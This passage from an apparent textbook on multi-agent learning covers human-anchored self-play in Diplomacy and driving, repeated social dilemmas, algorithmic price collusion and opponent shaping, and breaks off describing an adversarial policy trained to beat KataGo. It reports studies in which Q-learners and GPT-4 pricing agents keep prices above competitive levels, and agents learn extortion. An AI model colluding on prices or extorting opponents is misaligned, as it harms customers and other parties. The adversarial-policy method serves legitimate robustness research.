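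In chess and Go, adding search to a clone improved its predictions of human moves. Jacob and colleagues combined a clone of chess players rated 1900 to 1999 with a standard tree search, which has a similar penalty built in, and accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. At some settings, the combination predicted human moves better than the clone alone and also won more than 90% of games against it. Search probably helps because good players think ahead and a clone does not. Moving a policy away from a clone to gain reward can therefore bring it closer to human play, up to a point.

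### Expecting human play without copying it

A program that plays with people needs a realistic model of their play, but it doesn't have to repeat their mistakes. With a single $\lambda$, piKL gives every player, including the program, the same pull towards the anchor. Bakhtin and colleagues' variant, *DiL-piKL*, lets the program's own pull differ from the one it assumes for other players.

In each round of the search, DiL-piKL draws a $\lambda$ for every player from a range of values. A high value represents a player who follows human habits closely, and a low one represents a player who mostly pursues reward. After the search, the program chooses its own orders with a low $\lambda$. The other players don't know which type it is, so the search models them as responding to the whole range. For most turns the range was 0.0001 to 0.1, and the program played at 0.0001. It used higher values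 on the first turn to make its openings more varied and more human-like.

Drawing $\lambda$ from a range also makes the model of people assign a higher probability to blunders. In the junction example, drivers go 49% of the time if half of them have $\lambda = 1$ and the rest have $\lambda = 0.05$, close to the 45% when all of them have $\lambda = 0.1$. Now suppose that going is a blunder, with a reward 1 lower than waiting. Drivers in the uniform population then go about once in 200,000 times, while those in the mixed population still go about once in 50. If real drivers occasionally blunder, a program built on a model of the uniform population will be badly prepared.

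Training a best response to the clone has the opposite weakness. Clones blunder more often than people, so the program learns to rely on mistakes that people seldom make.

### The Diplodocus tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues replaced DORA's equilibrium search with DiL-piKL during self-play and kept the same human anchor throughout training. They trained two agents, each with two $\lambda$ values, and named each agent after its lower value, which was 0.0001 for Diplodocus-Low and 0.01 for Diplodocus-High.

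They then organised a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which one, and they received an hourly wage so that they had no financial reason to collude. Diplodocus-Low, Diplodocus-High, DORA and BRBot, an approximate best response to the clone, played 50 games each. The table ranks them by Elo among the 43 participants with at least five games, with standard errors for the scores.

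| Participant | Rank | Average score (%) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27 ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25 ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26 ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23 ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13 ± 3 | 50 |

An average player would score 14.3%, so DORA did about as well as a typical participant. The 14-point gap between DORA and Diplodocus-High is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The other gaps are much less certain. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly separate it from BRBot. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.

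Three expert players judged the programs' games without knowing which program was which. Each named one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed on which. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional and another called it very weak. One expert wrote that DORA seemed "to misjudge what humans are likely to do", which is to be expected of an agent trained only against copies of itself.

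### Why a human starting point wears off

A simpler approach would be to start self-play from a clone and then let it run without a penalty. The falling scores of human-initialised agents had already suggested that such agents don't stay close to human play. Bakhtin and colleagues measured this drift directly in 2022 by checking how often each agent's most likely move matched the human one in about 630 games held out of the clone's training data. DNVI, an agent that started from human play, moved away from it during self-play, while Diplodocus-High kept matching human moves with high accuracy.

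In games against a mixed population of programs, DNVI averaged 15%, barely more than DORA's 13%, while the Diplodocus agents averaged 29% and 28%. Self-play that starts from human play begins to move away from it immediately, because people make mistakes and so don't play an exact equilibrium. Training improves on those mistakes, and each improvement changes what the other copies should do. Nothing brings the policy back unless training continues to penalise departures from human play.

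### Half an hour of driving

Diplodocus shows that an anchor helps, but not how much human data the anchor needs. Cornelisse and colleagues measured this for driving in June 2026, with a method they call *spiced self-play*. They first trained a clone on 200 nine-second recordings (30 minutes in total) of experts driving Waymo cars. They then trained a policy from scratch for 20 billion steps of self-play, using their sparse reward for reaching the goal safely and a penalty, weighted at 0.075, for departing from the clone.

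The penalty is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, which reverses the order of the policies in piKL's penalty. It grows without limit if the policy stops taking an action that people take, whereas piKL's penalty mainly discourages actions that people avoid. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little in their own experiments.

In the main test, the policy drove one car through each of 10,000 new scenes while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the car's fault if the car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The table compares spiced self-play with plain self-play and with SMART, a leading imitation method.

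| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions (%) | Off-road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5 | 16.8 |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Anchoring self-play to 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of imitation on 52 days of data, and more data made little further difference. But cars left the road more than twice as often as with plain self-play. The share of drives that reached the goal without a collision or off-road event was 96.7% for plain self-play and 96.8% with the anchor, so the anchor changed the kind of failure more than the number of failures.

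The anchor still made at-fault collisions less severe. In plain self-play, 23.3% of them changed the car's velocity by more than 15 mph, enough to make serious injury much more likely. With the anchor, the share fell to 2.0%.

Anchoring also slowed the cars. Discounting rewards early arrival, and cars trained with plain self-play finished their drives in 3.8 seconds on average. Anchored cars took 6.4 seconds, left larger gaps and gave way more at junctions. The fall in collisions is therefore harder to interpret, because slower cars would probably collide less even if they had learned nothing about human conventions. Plain self-play with a penalty for speeding would help separate the effect of slower driving from that of learned conventions.

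The method also uses recorded data beyond the 30 minutes. Each training scene uses a real road layout, and every road user's starting position and goal come from the recording. Cornelisse and colleagues used up to 50,000 scenes from 125 hours of recorded traffic. With the same 30-minute anchor but only ten scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 14%. Positions and maps are easier to collect than clean examples of good driving, but self-play needed many of them.

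### Traffic that cannot react

Replayed drivers never brake, swerve or give way in response to the car. The replay test is therefore harsh on a policy that relies on cooperation, and it is unrealistic because people would often avoid the crash. A policy can also do well on the test by fitting itself to traffic that doesn't react to it. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars directly among replayed drivers, at-fault collisions in the replay test fell to 0.2–0.3%, lower than for any spiced policy. The rate was higher, at 0.8–1.2%, when these cars drove among copies of themselves.

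A second test used cars that follow their lanes and adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead using a simple formula. The table gives at-fault collision rates in 200 scenes chosen because many paths crossed. The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.5 points.

| Human driving data | Replayed traffic (%) | Traffic that adjusts its speed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 30 minutes | 2.6 | 2.8 |
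| 3 hours | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 30 hours | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The anchor's advantage is smaller when the other cars can react, and with three hours of data it nearly vanishes. The reactive cars aren't driven by people either, so the test doesn't show that the benefit would shrink on a real road. But the headline improvement from 2.1% to 0.7% depends partly on traffic that can't react. Diplodocus played against people, so its evidence for compatibility is stronger, even though it comes from fewer games.

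### What the anchor copies

A clone reproduces human errors and adds some of its own. The 30-minute driving clone reached its goal without a collision or off-road event in only 37% of replayed scenes. The policy trained with it as an anchor did so in 97%, so self-play corrected most of the clone's faults. Some of the extra off-road driving may be a clone fault that self-play did not correct.

The formula for $\pi(a)$ suggests that errors will last when the reward doesn't penalise them. Crashes reduce reward, so training moves the policy away from actions that cause them. But if people in the recordings roll through stop signs and the reward has no term for stop signs, nothing counteracts the anchor and the policy will roll through them too. Human data can therefore supply a missing convention, but it also supplies behaviour that people would not endorse.

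Tests of realism can hide this problem. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores simulated road users by how closely their behaviour matches recorded traffic. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) point out that when sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to collide or leave the road, agents that repeat the error score higher.

### A larger model as the anchor

SPACeR, the method in that paper, uses a much stronger anchor than spiced self-play does. Its reference model has about 3.2 million parameters, is trained on the Waymo dataset, and takes the whole scene as input. The policy it guides has about 65,000 parameters and takes as input only what is near its own car. SPACeR combines a KL penalty with a reward for actions to which the reference model assigns high probability, and trains the policy for a billion steps.

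On the Waymo challenge, SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the reference model. SPACeR's small policy also ran nearly ten times as fast as the large reference model, which matters to companies that test with simulated traffic.

The anchor didn't have to be very good. In SPACeR, a reference model with 0.3 million parameters scored only 0.636, yet the policy trained with it reached 0.732. In Spiced self-play, the score rose from 0.680 without an anchor to 0.725 with 30 minutes of human data, and more data did not raise it further. The scores aren't directly comparable between the two papers, and SPACeR varied the size of the reference model, not the amount of human driving data. Still, both results suggest that most of the gain in realism comes from having even a roughly human anchor.

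Chang and colleagues removed parts of SPACeR one at a time and found that the KL penalty accounts for most of the improvement in realism. Adding the penalty to the reward for reaching the goal gave a realism score of 0.73, while adding only the reward for likely actions gave 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 of the ordinary reward. With the penalty in place, they could drop the reward for reaching the goal without losing realism. But pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths during training for the main vehicle results. Cornelisse and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell how much of the realism came from the anchor and how much from sharing the road with recorded people.

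### Does an anchor hold self-play back?

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) argue against anchors because penalising departures from recorded driving ties a policy to the recordings, while self-play is meant to explore beyond them. Recordings consist mostly of routine driving and contain few of the rare situations that matter most for safety.

TerraZero trains without human demonstrations, using a detailed hand-written reward with randomly varied weights. It adds scripted jaywalkers, crashed cars and construction zones to real maps. One policy scored 70.87 out of 100 on InterPlan, a test of rare situations like these, where the best earlier planner had scored 63.66. A separately trained TerraZero policy scored 0.740 for vehicle realism, compared with 0.741 for SPACeR, and had a collision rate of 0.6%, compared with SPACeR's 3.6%.

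TerraZero therefore shows that self-play can produce fairly human-like driving without an anchor, but not that an anchor would have made the driving worse. The two systems differ in their rewards, simulators and computing power, and the InterPlan comparison includes no anchored self-play policy. Training TerraZero with and without an anchor, with everything else unchanged, would test the argument.

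TerraZero's designers also supplied the convention for which side to drive on, but through the map and the reward instead of recorded driving. The maps record the legal direction of every lane, and the reward penalises driving against it, so the policies drive on the left in left-hand traffic. Wu and colleagues nonetheless describe this behaviour as emerging without explicit supervision.

That option is harder to use for pedestrians, who have no lanes and follow fewer written rules. SPACeR still scored higher than TerraZero on realism for pedestrians and cyclists, at 0.729 to 0.688.

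## Can agents that learn independently reach outcomes nobody would endorse?

When one designer trains every agent, a bad joint result means the reward or the training needs fixing. Agents with different owners can produce a bad result even when each has the reward its owner wanted. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each suspect's best response is to confess, but both serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

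Peysakhovich and Lerer distinguish social dilemmas like this one from coordination games like the stag hunt, where the best joint outcome is an equilibrium. In a social dilemma it isn't, so learners tend to drift away from it even if they start there. Repeating the game can make cooperation stable. This helps players who would otherwise both lose, but when the players are firms that would otherwise compete, it hurts their customers.

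### When cooperation pays

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares learning programs with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 40, 40 | 12, 50 |
| **Defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. In a repeated game, players can also respond to what happened before. Suppose both use *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. If $R$ is the reward for mutual cooperation, a player who keeps cooperating earns $R$ in every round. A player who defects earns 50 once and 25 in every later round. With discount factor $\gamma$, cooperating is at least as good when

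$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} \ge 50 + \frac{25\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{50-R}{25}.$$

For $R = 40$ the threshold is 0.4. At a discount factor of 0.5, cooperating is worth 80 and defecting 75, while at 0.3 cooperating is worth about 57 and defecting about 61. A player can always secure 25 a round by defecting, so no punishment is harsher than grim trigger's. No other strategy can therefore sustain steady cooperation below the threshold.

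Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If both players always defect, neither gains by changing, whatever the discount factor. Cooperating is also risky. At a discount factor of 0.5, a grim trigger player who meets a constant defector earns 37, compared with 50 for defecting from the start. Grim trigger is therefore better only if the other player uses it with probability above 72%. At a discount factor of 0.75, the required probability falls to 27%.

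### Q-learners and people in the same game

Kasberger and colleagues used three values of $R$ and four discount factors. Their programs were independent Q-learners, each with its own table of estimated returns. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, earning $r$ and reaching state $s'$, a learner changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right).$$

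The state was the pair of moves from the previous round, so each table had only eight entries. The learners chose moves at random at first, then did so less often as play continued. The same two learners played until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion rounds in total. The researchers then recorded 1,000 further rounds, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each version of the game.

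The human results came from earlier laboratory studies and 240 new participants. For people, the discount factor was the probability that the game continued for another round. The table shows how often the programs and people cooperated, in per cent.

| Discount factor | $R=32$: programs / people | $R=40$: programs / people | $R=48$: programs / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
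| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | Under 1 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.90 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the programs in all twelve versions, and significantly more in eight. The gap is most striking at 0.75 with $R = 40$, where the programs almost never learned to cooperate even though cooperation is an equilibrium and, by the calculation above, not very risky.

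More exploration raised the programs' cooperation in some settings and lowered it in others. When Kasberger and colleagues increased the expected number of random visits to each table entry from 20 to 1,000, the programs overtook people in cooperation by two to four percentage points at a discount factor of 0.95 with $R$ at 40 or 48. But at a discount factor of 0.90 with $R = 40$, the programs' cooperation fell from 39% to about 20%.

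People and the programs also cooperated in different ways. Grim trigger, *tit-for-tat* (copying the other player's last move) and their variants accounted for 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies in the four versions that most favoured cooperation. The programs often learned *win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. They also learned a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues had not seen documented before and named *win-shift, lose-shift*. It cooperates only if both players have just defected, so two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

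At a discount factor of 0.95 with $R = 48$, 64% of the programs used win-shift, lose-shift. Two programs using it average 36.5 points each per round, whereas steady cooperation would earn them 48. The strategy is also easy to exploit. Against it, a constant defector would earn 50 and 25 in alternate rounds, while the program using it would earn 12 and 25. Kasberger and colleagues trace the strategy to a coincidence in training. Two learners that have been defecting may both try cooperating at about the same time, earn 48, and learn to cooperate after mutual defection, without finding out that they could cooperate in every round.

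The comparison between programs and people is imperfect because the programs had finished learning, whereas the human figures include people's early games. People also changed partners between games. When the researchers rematched programs within groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10% except at a discount factor of 0.95 with $R$ at 40 or 48. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. The finding that programs rarely cooperate is therefore more robust than the finding about which strategies they use.

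An older experiment showed a similar conflict in a game with movement and many steps. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo and colleagues trained two independent deep Q-learners to collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent could also fire a beam that temporarily removed its rival from the game. Firing earned no points directly, but it left more apples for the agent that fired. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and became more aggressive when apples were scarce. They learned this aggression even though each agent's reward correctly described its own interest.

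### Two sellers learn to charge more

In a market, the danger is that sellers cooperate too well. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two independent Q-learners in charge of competing firms. Each was rewarded with its own firm's profit. The products were similar but not identical, and each cost 1 to make. In every period both firms chose one of 15 prices, and firm $i$ sold

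$$q_i = \frac{e^{4(2-p_i)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)} + e^{4(2-p_2)} + 1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy neither product. If the firms play only once, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, and each earns about 0.22. Their joint profit is highest at the monopoly price of about 1.92, where each earns about 0.34. But if one firm charges 1.92, the other can earn about 0.41 for one period by charging 1.66. The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. In repeated play, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor is at least about 0.4, and Calvano and colleagues set it at 0.95.

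Each learner knew only the previous period's two prices and its own profits. That still made 225 states and 3,375 table entries. The learners could not communicate and had no instructions to collude. To measure the outcome, the researchers compared the average profit $\bar\pi$ after training with the profit in the one-shot equilibrium, $\pi^N$, and the profit under monopoly, $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

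A value of 0 means full competition and 100% means perfect collusion.

| Setting | Profit gain $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| Two firms, main setting | 85% |
| Two firms, across all learning and exploration rates tested | 70–90% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by forcing one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both then returned to the original price over about five to seven periods. This punishment made the initial cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, typically reducing the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4%.

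The firms' owners might well endorse this outcome, since they got what they asked for, but their customers would not. The reward contained no term for customers.

### Collusion, or a failure to learn?

High prices alone don't prove collusion in economists' sense. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls collusion genuine if the threat of punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, and spurious if undercutting would be profitable but the pricing programs haven't learned this.

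The distinction became important after Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices among Q-learners that could not remember past prices and so could not punish anyone. In their reply, Calvano and colleagues attributed the high prices to how these programs explored. Asker and colleagues had started every table entry at an unrealistically high value, which makes a program try each action until its estimate falls to a realistic level. Calvano and colleagues repeated the test with identical products that cost 1 to make. Prices again stayed well above cost with the high starting values, but with random exploration, programs without memory almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07.

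Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, disputes this defence. Programs form their first estimates while their rivals are also exploring, and these estimates can persist after exploration stops. If both programs stop exploring together, they may never learn that a lower price would now earn more. Lambin replicated the 2020 experiment, reports that it produces high prices even without memory, and argues that the apparent punishments are a side effect of learning and do not cause the high prices. Calvano and colleagues, however, had found only modest gains without memory, barely more than the spacing of the 15 prices would create alone.

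The two accounts are partly compatible, because what led a pair to high prices can differ from what keeps it there. In about half of the runs in the 2020 main setting, each program's prices were a best response to the strategy the other had learned, so undercutting would not have been more profitable, even if the pair had reached that price through chance experiments. In the other half, at least one program had a better response available, though the average loss from not using it was tiny.

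*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) proves that spurious collusion can occur among Q-learners that start with a table of zeros and explore for a limited time. With positive probability, all the firms charge the same high price throughout exploration. They never try undercutting, so they never learn that it would be profitable, and the price locks in. The same argument shows that the competitive price can lock in too. The proof's lower bound on the probability comes from one specific sequence of choices, so it gives little indication of how often this happens. The paper also gives conditions under which the firms learn to punish deviations, so the same algorithm can produce either kind of collusion.

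If poor exploration causes high prices, more exploration should lower them. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) argues that insufficient exploration can explain apparently collusive profits, and the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which enough random exploration eliminates collusion. But the owners choose how much their programs explore. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) models this choice as a game and finds that in every equilibrium both owners earn more than they would under competition. Owners pursuing profit therefore can't be relied on to choose enough exploration to eliminate collusion.

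### Could it happen in a real market?

The programs in the 2020 experiment needed about a million periods to settle. If prices change once an hour, that is more than a century. Training in a simulator beforehand would help only if the learned behaviour transferred to new rivals. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from separate runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. This test, a form of cross-play, showed that each pair had learned its own convention. But the new pairs recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original training time.

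In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) consider this setup unrealistic because the competing firms all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though a firm could do better with another pricing rule. They argue that such synchronisation would itself suggest an explicit cartel agreement, and that competition authorities don't yet have reason to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms.

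Better algorithms weaken the objection about time. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) replaced the tables with neural networks that can choose any price in a range and apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices. These networks could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, about six years if prices are set hourly. Learned punishments made a one-period price change unprofitable in 36% of tests. In the rest, a firm could usually gain only a few hundredths of a per cent by deviating. Frick's firms still used identical algorithms in a simple, unchanging market, so the objection about synchronisation remains.

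Evidence from real markets is suggestive. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. As Calvano and colleagues note, studies like this usually can't identify why prices rose, and the stations may not have used reinforcement learning at all.

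Language models may not need a long training period, because the text they were pretrained on already covers prices and competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a market much like the one above. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how much more. An earlier version of Kasberger and colleagues' study found that GPT-3.5's cooperation rate barely changed with the discount factor or the reward for cooperation. Both models are old, so these results are a weak guide to how current models would behave.

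### Learning to shape an opponent

A designer who controlled both players in the prisoner's dilemma could solve it by making them share rewards. With $R = 40$, a player that puts weight $w$ on the other's payoff and $1 - w$ on its own does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, if $w$ is above about 0.34. Separate owners have no obvious reason to accept this, and two firms that shared their profits would be a cartel.

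*Opponent shaping* leaves the rewards alone and makes an agent's updates account for its effect on the other's learning, which independent learners ignore. Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), known as LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is about to take a learning step of $\eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, and updates its own parameters in the direction

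$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \eta\left(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\right)\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1.$$

The first term is the ordinary update. The second combines how agent 1's policy affects agent 2's learning step with how much that step benefits agent 1.

In matching pennies, the second term changes the matcher's slope from $4y$ to $4y - 16\eta x$. With $\eta = 1/16$ this is $4y - x$, and the mismatcher's slope becomes $-4x - y$. The same slopes stopped the players from circling earlier, but here the pull towards one half comes from each player anticipating the other's reply, so neither player has to know the equilibrium in advance.

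In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the second term favours reciprocity. If agent 1 cooperates more often after agent 2 has cooperated, agent 2 earns more by cooperating and learns to do so. Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA learners usually cooperated by playing something like tit-for-tat, whereas ordinary policy-gradient learners mostly defected. The method can't produce cooperation when the game is played only once, because defecting earns agent 2 an extra 10 or 13 points whatever agent 1 does.

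LOLA needs agent 2's parameters, or an estimate of them, and an accurate model of how agent 2 learns. It looks only one update ahead. When two LOLA agents learn together, each wrongly models the other as an ordinary learner. Later methods address some of these limits. Stable Opponent Shaping (2019) adjusts the strength of the shaping term so that it doesn't push the agents away from stable equilibria, and COLA (2022) trains the two agents' predictions of each other to be consistent.

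Model-Free Opponent Shaping (2022) removes the need to know the opponent's parameters. It treats the opponent's entire course of learning as one long game and trains an agent to earn as much as possible over all of it. Two such agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But against an ordinary learner, the agent learned extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the opponent's best option while the agent keeps most of the gains. An agent trained this way pursues its owner's reward over a longer horizon, so in a pricing game it would have a reason to teach its rival to keep prices high.

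## How robust are agents trained by self-play?

The pricing programs lost most of their extra profit when they faced rivals from other training runs, even though the market had not changed. Whether an agent counts as robust depends on what differs between training and use. The agent may face a new environment (such as a city it has never driven in), unfamiliar players whose habits differ from those of its copies, or an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Self-play agents have done well in new environments, had mixed results with unfamiliar players, and done badly against opponents trained to beat them.

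### How Gigaflow trained

Some of the best evidence for robustness comes from Gigaflow, a driving system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple. Its policy drove 1.6 billion km in simulation in under ten days, using one machine with eight graphics processors, at a total cost of less than $8,000. The machine simulated 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and a single network controlled every road user.

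Gigaflow gives its drivers random reward weights, as the later Tartu study did, because more driving would add little variety if every copy drove alike. The basic penalty for a crash ranges from 0 to 3, and a few drivers go against the traffic. Road users also vary in length from 0.8 to 7 metres, and in width, top speed and response to the controls, so the same network learns to move like a pedestrian or a van. The policy can't observe other drivers' weights or destinations, so it has to cope with unpredictable behaviour.

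The policy learns almost nothing from most driving, which is uneventful, because the value network already predicts the outcome and the advantages are close to zero. Gigaflow discards this data, about 80% of the total, which more than doubled training speed and, in a smaller experiment, also improved the final policy. Discarding it gives more weight to rare events, but only to those that happen in the simulation.

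### What Gigaflow's tests measure

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without any further training. The CARLA figures are averages over three sets of routes.

| Benchmark | Other cars | Gigaflow | Best earlier driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Rule-based cars, plus staged hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Follow their lanes and adjust their speed | 93.8 | 92.2 |
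| Waymax | Follow recorded paths and adjust their speed | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The researchers devised the Waymax score themselves, combining progress, collisions and leaving the road. But Gigaflow also collided much less often than the best earlier driver, in 0.43% of scenes compared with 4.59%.

The policy trained on eight CARLA maps, which the program randomly stretched, sheared and reflected, so CARLA's roads were not entirely new to it. The nuPlan and Waymax maps come from real cities, including Singapore, where people drive on the left. Good scores on these maps are strong evidence that the policy can handle new roads.

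Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe these tests as driving among people, but they are weaker evidence that the agent can handle new drivers. The recordings supply only the other cars' starting positions and, in Waymax, their paths. A simple formula, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), controls those cars' speed. The nuPlan test also requires little negotiation. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues showed in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) that a planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions can come close to the top score.

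The researchers also reviewed the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, an IDM car caused the crash, for instance by swerving into the policy's car, or road users already overlapped when the scene began. These are the developers' own judgements, but they suggest that the benchmark can measure little further improvement.

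In a different test, 50 copies of the Gigaflow policy shared a road network and drove over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco.

This comparison is weak evidence of how safe the policy would be among people, because all 50 drivers had the same cautious reward weights. The researchers also removed the random noise in the cars' movements, let the cars react more often than in training, and made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side, which gave every car a safety margin.

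The test shows that copies of the agent coordinate extremely well, as self-play trains them to do, and that they make a stable traffic simulator. Human drivers, however, share the road with people who are tired, distracted or in a hurry.

### New roads are easier than new drivers

Two studies that trained policies on real road layouts help separate the effect of new roads from that of new drivers. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trained policies by self-play in scenes from the Waymo dataset. The policies collided in 0.38% of training scenes and 0.44% of 10,000 new ones, and reached their goals more than 99.8% of the time in both. With at least 10,000 training scenes, self-play performance did not differ significantly between training scenes and new ones.

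Distelzweig and colleagues changed the other drivers instead. They selected 1,000 Waymo scenes with merges, blocked lanes and other conflicts, and tested each planner in eight kinds of traffic. A drive scores zero if the planner's car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. The table compares a self-play policy with PDM, a rule-based planner that won a nuPlan competition in 2023.

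| Other cars | Self-play policy | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.2 |
| SMART, which imitates recorded drivers | 47.2 | 30.4 |
| IDM | 45.1 | 24.1 |
| Mix of aggressive, normal and cautious drivers | 42.6 | 12.7 |
| Replayed recordings | 37.1 | 20.7 |

The self-play policy scored 12 to 22 points lower in other traffic than among copies of itself. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. PDM had never trained with these copies, yet it also did better among them than in most other traffic, so they are probably easier for any driver to drive among.

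The policy caused almost no collisions at any stage of training when it drove among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars and did not steadily improve over 100 billion training steps. Adding rewards for comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap between the two rates.

Even so, the self-play policy beat PDM and a SMART planner in seven of the eight kinds of traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues got better results by combining it with PDM. In the combination, PDM drives by default, and the self-play policy takes over only when all 15 of PDM's candidate manoeuvres score zero. This combination scored 57.1 in IDM traffic.

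Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's randomised rewards and enormous scale for narrowing this gap. Randomising the rewards is probably not enough on its own, since the Tartu drivers also trained with random reward weights and still relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. Training Gigaflow at full scale with fixed weights would show how much the randomisation contributes.

A real car also has to work out where everything is, whereas Gigaflow's policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expect that simulating realistic camera images would make each training step require much more computation. Chang and colleagues describe TerraTransfer as a way around this that aligns a self-play policy with a pretrained vision network and needs no human demonstrations. *Pictura* (2026) applies self-play to a perspective view of the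 road, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also extends the method beyond planning. More realistic input does not, however, expose the policy to less familiar drivers.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

None of these driving tests used an opponent trained to make the policy fail. Researchers have run that test most thoroughly in Go. If $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the share of games that an opponent $\pi'$ wins against a policy $\pi$, the policy's exploitability is

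$$\max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v,$$

where $v$, the value of the game, is ½ if the players take each colour equally often. Nobody can check every possible opponent in Go, so any opponent that researchers find gives only a lower bound. One that wins 97% of its games shows that exploitability is at least 0.47. A failed search for such an opponent proves nothing, because a better search might succeed.

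In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, and the researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

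They trained the adversary as follows.

1. Freeze a copy of KataGo and give the adversary a network with random parameters.
2. Play the two against each other, and train the adversary only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
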